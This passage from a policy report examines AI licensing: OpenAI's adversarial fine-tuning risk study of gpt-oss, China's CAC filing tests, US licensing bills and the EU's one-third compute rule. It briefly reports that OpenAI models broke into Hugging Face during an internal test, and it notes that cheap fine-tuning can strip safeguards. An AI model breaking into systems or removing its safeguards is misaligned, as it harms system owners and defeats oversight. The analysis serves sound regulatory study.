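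A developer therefore has to judge the danger before it publishes a model's weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (August 2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assessed how much harm someone could do by deliberately fine-tuning gpt-oss. They trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with other open and closed models. The fine-tuned versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its High risk level. They were at most slightly ahead of existing open models in biology and did not greatly advance what open models could do. These results helped persuade OpenAI to release gpt-oss.

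This was a better test than checking only the finished model's refusals, because OpenAI assumed that some users would remove them. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and it could measure only the capabilities its researchers knew how to draw out in 2025. Others can keep improving their methods on the same weights indefinitely.

Comparing a new model with existing open ones also lets small increases in risk add up when every developer does it. The comparison is fair to each developer, since withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equivalent. But if ten releases in a row each make attackers 5% more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor, even though together they make attackers about 63% more capable (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities would avoid this. OpenAI's comparison with its High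 level partly serves that purpose, but a limit that one company sets for itself doesn't bind the others.

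## Licenses required by statute: China's filing system and Western proposals

An open-weight license is a private contract, so a company that dislikes the terms can pick another model. A statute can require every provider to get permission, whichever model it uses. China has required this for chatbots and similar services offered to the public since 2023. American legislators have proposed licensing several times but haven't enacted it. The European Union requires developers to document their models and notify regulators, but not to get permission first.

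### A filing that works as a license

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, effective August 15. Article 17 covers services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes most chatbots open to the public. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023).

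Chinese regulators have developed a filing for large models that works as a license, because a company must complete it before launch and officials can reject it. This requirement can barely be inferred from Article 17. The separate algorithm filing roughly just puts a company's details on record, as the Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, suggests, and a company has ten working days after launch to submit it.

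Under Guangzhou's official filing guide, a company gets a form from the provincial office of the CAC, tests its own model and writes a security assessment report. It submits the report with its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labeling training data, test questions and list of blocked keywords. It also supplies two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters and one without, so officials can see how much the model depends on the filters.

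Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If it fails, the company can change the documents or the model and try again. If it passes, the province sends the application to the national CAC, which does its own review and issues a filing number. A company that fails at the national stage has to start again.

The rules don't apply to a tool that only a company's own employees use. It is less clear whether they apply to sales to other businesses. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), some lawyers think a service for a closed group of named clients falls outside the rules, while others think "the public" includes businesses if anyone can buy the product.

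Article 20 also lets the CAC have overseas services blocked if they break Chinese rules. Foreign companies therefore tend to build on a Chinese model that has already passed. Mercedes-Benz used one from ByteDance for its in-car assistant, while Siemens filed its own model. In both cases, a legal entity in China is responsible, and regulators can punish it if something goes wrong.

### What the tests measure

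TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, lists 31 risks that the security assessment checks for. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include unfair business practices, violations of privacy and inaccurate answers in specialized services. A national standard replaced TC260-003 in November 2025.

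Under the 2024 standard, a provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse everything political.

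These tests measure a model's answers much more than its capabilities. A model that could break into a power company's network might pass if its answers about politics were acceptable. The 90% pass mark would also be far too low for dangerous capabilities, because a model can pass while giving 100 bad answers in 1,000. China's system is good evidence that a state can run a licensing scheme for AI, but it is weak evidence that licensing can keep dangerous capabilities from the public.

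Outsiders know less about how officials apply the rules than about what the rules say. Bit Wise notes in *SB 1047 with socialist characteristics* that debate has focused on the text and how it softened between the draft and the final version. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of a Hangzhou AI company whose model had failed its first review. The employee said the reason wasn't very clear, so the company asked its peers what to change, and the whole process took months.

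### Registration and fine-tuned models

A company building a product on a model that has already passed only has to register the product with the local CAC office. According to the Guangzhou guide, it doesn't have to submit a security assessment report. The office still asks who runs the product, which model it uses and how the company will handle illegal content.

A company that fine-tunes a model may lose access to this route. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, an analysis by lawyers, says that writing prompts or connecting a model to a company's documents doesn't normally change its status, but substantial further training can if it produces an independent model under the company's control. The authorities have published no numerical limit, so the lawyers consider whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed substantially, who controls the model and who is responsible for its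 output. A company that runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers for the public normally needs the full filing, even if it hasn't altered the model.

AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* gives a simpler rule, that fine-tuned and independently deployed models need the full filing. AppInChina sells services to companies entering China, so it has some reason to favor the cautious answer. But caution seems sensible while no one has published how much fine-tuning triggers the full filing. A bank that only wants its model to use banking terms correctly can achieve much of this with prompts and documents instead of fine-tuning, and so keep the simpler procedure.

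### Numbers, speed and small firms

In China, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 products had completed registration by October 31, 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier totals in the table come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and AppInChina.

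| Date | Services with a full filing | Registered products |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Approvals have risen from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 67 a month in September and October 2026. As ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out, the totals count services, so they don't show how many models or companies have passed. The CAC's notice also gives no figure for refusals, so it is hard to say how strict the check is.

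Beijing's city government says it has cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Other filings seem to take much longer. etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) reports that Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on Apple's phones, completed its filing on July 8, 2026. If the digits 20250616 in its filing number are the date the process began, the filing took almost 13 months, though Apple may have caused some of the delay.

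Filing takes about as much work for a startup as for Alibaba. Both have to write thousands of test questions, and the 2024 standard requires a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords. A two-month wait may be a nuisance for a large company, but it could use up a third of the cash of a startup with six months left. There is little public evidence on what small firms spend on filing, and the CAC's totals don't include companies that gave up.

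Registration probably spares many small firms these costs. It was less common than the full filing in 2025, but in September and October 2026 new registrations outnumbered new filings by 224 to 133. However, a registered product depends on a larger company's model. If the supplier raises its price, the small firm must find another approved model or complete the full filing itself.

Companies have reason to take the rules seriously. In July 2023, shortly before the rules took effect, a large app store removed about 100 ChatGPT-related apps that lacked the licenses it said they needed. In April 2026, the CAC began a campaign against missing filings and other offenses. In the first stage, officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), app stores must now check compliance before they list a service, so the regulator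 doesn't have to find every unfiled product itself.

### Western proposals from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which became a common starting point for Western proposals. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and that capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, duties to register and report, and a way to enforce compliance. One option for enforcement was licensing, in which a government might require a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps also to develop one.

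The paper was more cautious about licensing than its reputation suggests. It warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risks justified, and it reserved licensing for activities that might cause large-scale harm and that milder rules couldn't control. Models have since become much better at cyberattacks, so that condition is easier to meet now.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing in a legislative framework that September. An independent body would have licensed developers of advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Developers would have had to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents, and the body could have audited the developers.

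The senators' later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, was narrower. Under it, the Department of Energy would test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that refused to take part couldn't deploy its model. The department could demand the code, training data and weights. It could also propose a new definition of the covered models, but only Congress could approve it. This would keep officials from widening the law on their own, although Congress may be slow to act when better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power.

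### The bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act, the main House bill of 2026, on July 23. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organizations to assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A developer could therefore start without permission, but the government could stop it later.

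The bill grew out of a broader draft from June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes that version, which applied to developers that built the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Each violation could have cost up to $1 million a day.

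Senate negotiators have considered letting the federal government block unsafe AI models. Their draft would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The proposal closest to a classic license is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which she released as an outline on October 1. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve AI companies worth $1 billion or more, while a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. They would need approval again every ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

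| Proposal | Who needs permission | Power to stop a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Developers of advanced or high-risk models | Withholding a license |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, through compulsory testing | Barring deployment if the developer doesn't comply |
| Frontier Act, 2026 | Auditors | Suspending development if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
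| National AI Charter Act, 2026 outline | AI companies, and high-risk systems before release | Refusing a charter or release, or ordering a shutdown |

Jayapal's outline doesn't define an "AI company", so a small business that adapts an open model can't tell whether it would need a charter. A congressional vote also seems a poor way to judge a technical applicant, because members could hold up a charter over an unrelated issue, such as where the company plans to build a data center.

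None of these proposals was law at the start of December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act and might advance it without Obernolte. President Trump can still veto a bill, and his June executive order on AI security expressly avoided creating a licensing requirement. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

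### Checking before harm and revoking afterwards

Supporters of licensing want someone to check a model before it can hurt anyone, because the threat of lawsuits makes companies careful only up to the amount they can pay. If a developer worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, its owners lose at most $10 billion.

Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar case when she endorsed Jayapal's outline. Banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to accept public terms before doing business, and she sees no reason to treat AI companies differently. Her comparison is fair about the size of the possible harm but weaker about testing for safety. A drug regulator can check whether patients in a trial recovered. There is no equally settled way to show that a general-purpose AI model is safe, and its next version may behave differently.

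Some of the danger comes before release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before a license to deploy would have been required. A license to train would cover that stage, but the regulator would have to judge a model that didn't exist yet. The regulator could still examine the developer's security and its plans for containing the model, which are probably the right things to check at that point.

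A regulator can also revoke a license, so it doesn't have to get every decision right at the start. But the threat of revocation is hard to believe once hospitals and banks rely on a model, because an overnight shutdown would hurt them as well as the developer. Customers need time to switch, and the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to replace Claude. Smaller penalties, such as a ban on signing up new customers or training a larger model, would be easier to use and therefore more likely to change a developer's behavior.

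The June export order showed that the US government can stop a model without a licensing law. A good statute could require the regulator to give notice and reasons, and could let the developer appeal. Developers have few of these protections today, which is perhaps the most practical argument for licensing now.

### Incumbents, entrants and what the regulator knows

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale and be able to revoke licenses. Many critics suspected that OpenAI, as a leading company, wanted to keep competitors out of its market. Licensing could have that effect even if Altman was sincere, because established companies have the staff to advise a regulator on its rules, and the rules will tend to resemble what those companies already do.

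The cost of compliance is also a heavier burden for newcomers. If a license costs $5 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork, that is 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and half of revenue for one earning $10 million. Supporters answer that the law can exempt small companies, as the June draft did. But a revenue threshold would also exempt a startup with a dangerous model and few customers. A threshold based on training compute would cover that startup and still exempt most small firms, which can't afford training runs large enough to reach it.

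Opponents should also compare licensing with what would happen without it. Incumbents already influence the secret framework for trusted partners, and published criteria might reduce that influence.

A regulator also knows less about a model than the applicant, which has worked with it for months and may have noticed problems that no standard test covers. The Risk Evaluation Act would partly address this by letting officials demand the weights and training data. The regulator would still need people who could interpret that material, and developers can usually pay them more.

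The Frontier Act would let specialists do the work instead, but this creates another moral hazard if the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose there are five licensed auditors, and each independently has an 80% chance of failing a careless developer. If the developer is assigned one at random, it has a 20% chance of passing. If it can consult all five before choosing, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one that will pass it (1 − 0.8⁵). A regulator that assigns auditors would avoid much of this problem, even if the developer still pays them.

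Another objection to licensing is that a government can use it to control speech, as China's system shows. Western bills concentrate on catastrophic risk, but a regulator with broad discretion could hinder a developer whose politics it disliked, as the California ruling on retaliation against Anthropic suggests. Allowing officials to refuse a license "in the public interest" would increase this risk, while narrow statutory criteria and access to the courts would reduce it.

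### What legislators enacted instead

American states have mostly chosen disclosure, with some outside checks. California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois requires them to undergo independent audits. A New York law that takes full effect on January 1, 2027 requires them to register with the state.

Registration lets a state identify developers, and an audit shows whether they follow their own plans. Neither requires an official to decide that a model is safe enough to release. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the Frontier Act as introduced would have moved the three states' frontier safety rules to the federal level. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

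### Europe's one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require a license for general-purpose models either. Providers must document their models and respect copyright. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations, its provider must also notify the European Commission and assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can restrict a model or have it withdrawn, a power similar to revoking a license, even though it never issued one.

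Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power that went into training the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning falls below this threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) treats the figure as a presumption and significant change to the model as the underlying test. The rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose further training never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

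Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at roughly six operations per parameter per token (6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³). That exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵. A hospital group that fine-tuned the model on 1 billion tokens would use 6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.002% of the original training compute. It would need to train on about 17 trillion tokens to become a provider.

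Developers often keep their training compute secret. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the limit becomes one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for any other model. The hospital group's compute is still less than 1/5,000 of the first limit.

The substitute figures can matter for smaller models. A company might spend 10²³ operations adapting a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ to train. If it knows the original figure, its threshold is 10²⁴ and it isn't a provider. If it can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold drops to about 3.3 × 10²² and the company becomes a provider. Companies therefore have a reason to ask the developer for the figure before starting.

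A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The one-third test gives companies a threshold they can calculate, which China's approach to fine-tuning lacks. But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. A short training run can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Whoever did this wouldn't become a provider under the test, but a company that used far more compute to teach the same model 20 languages might.
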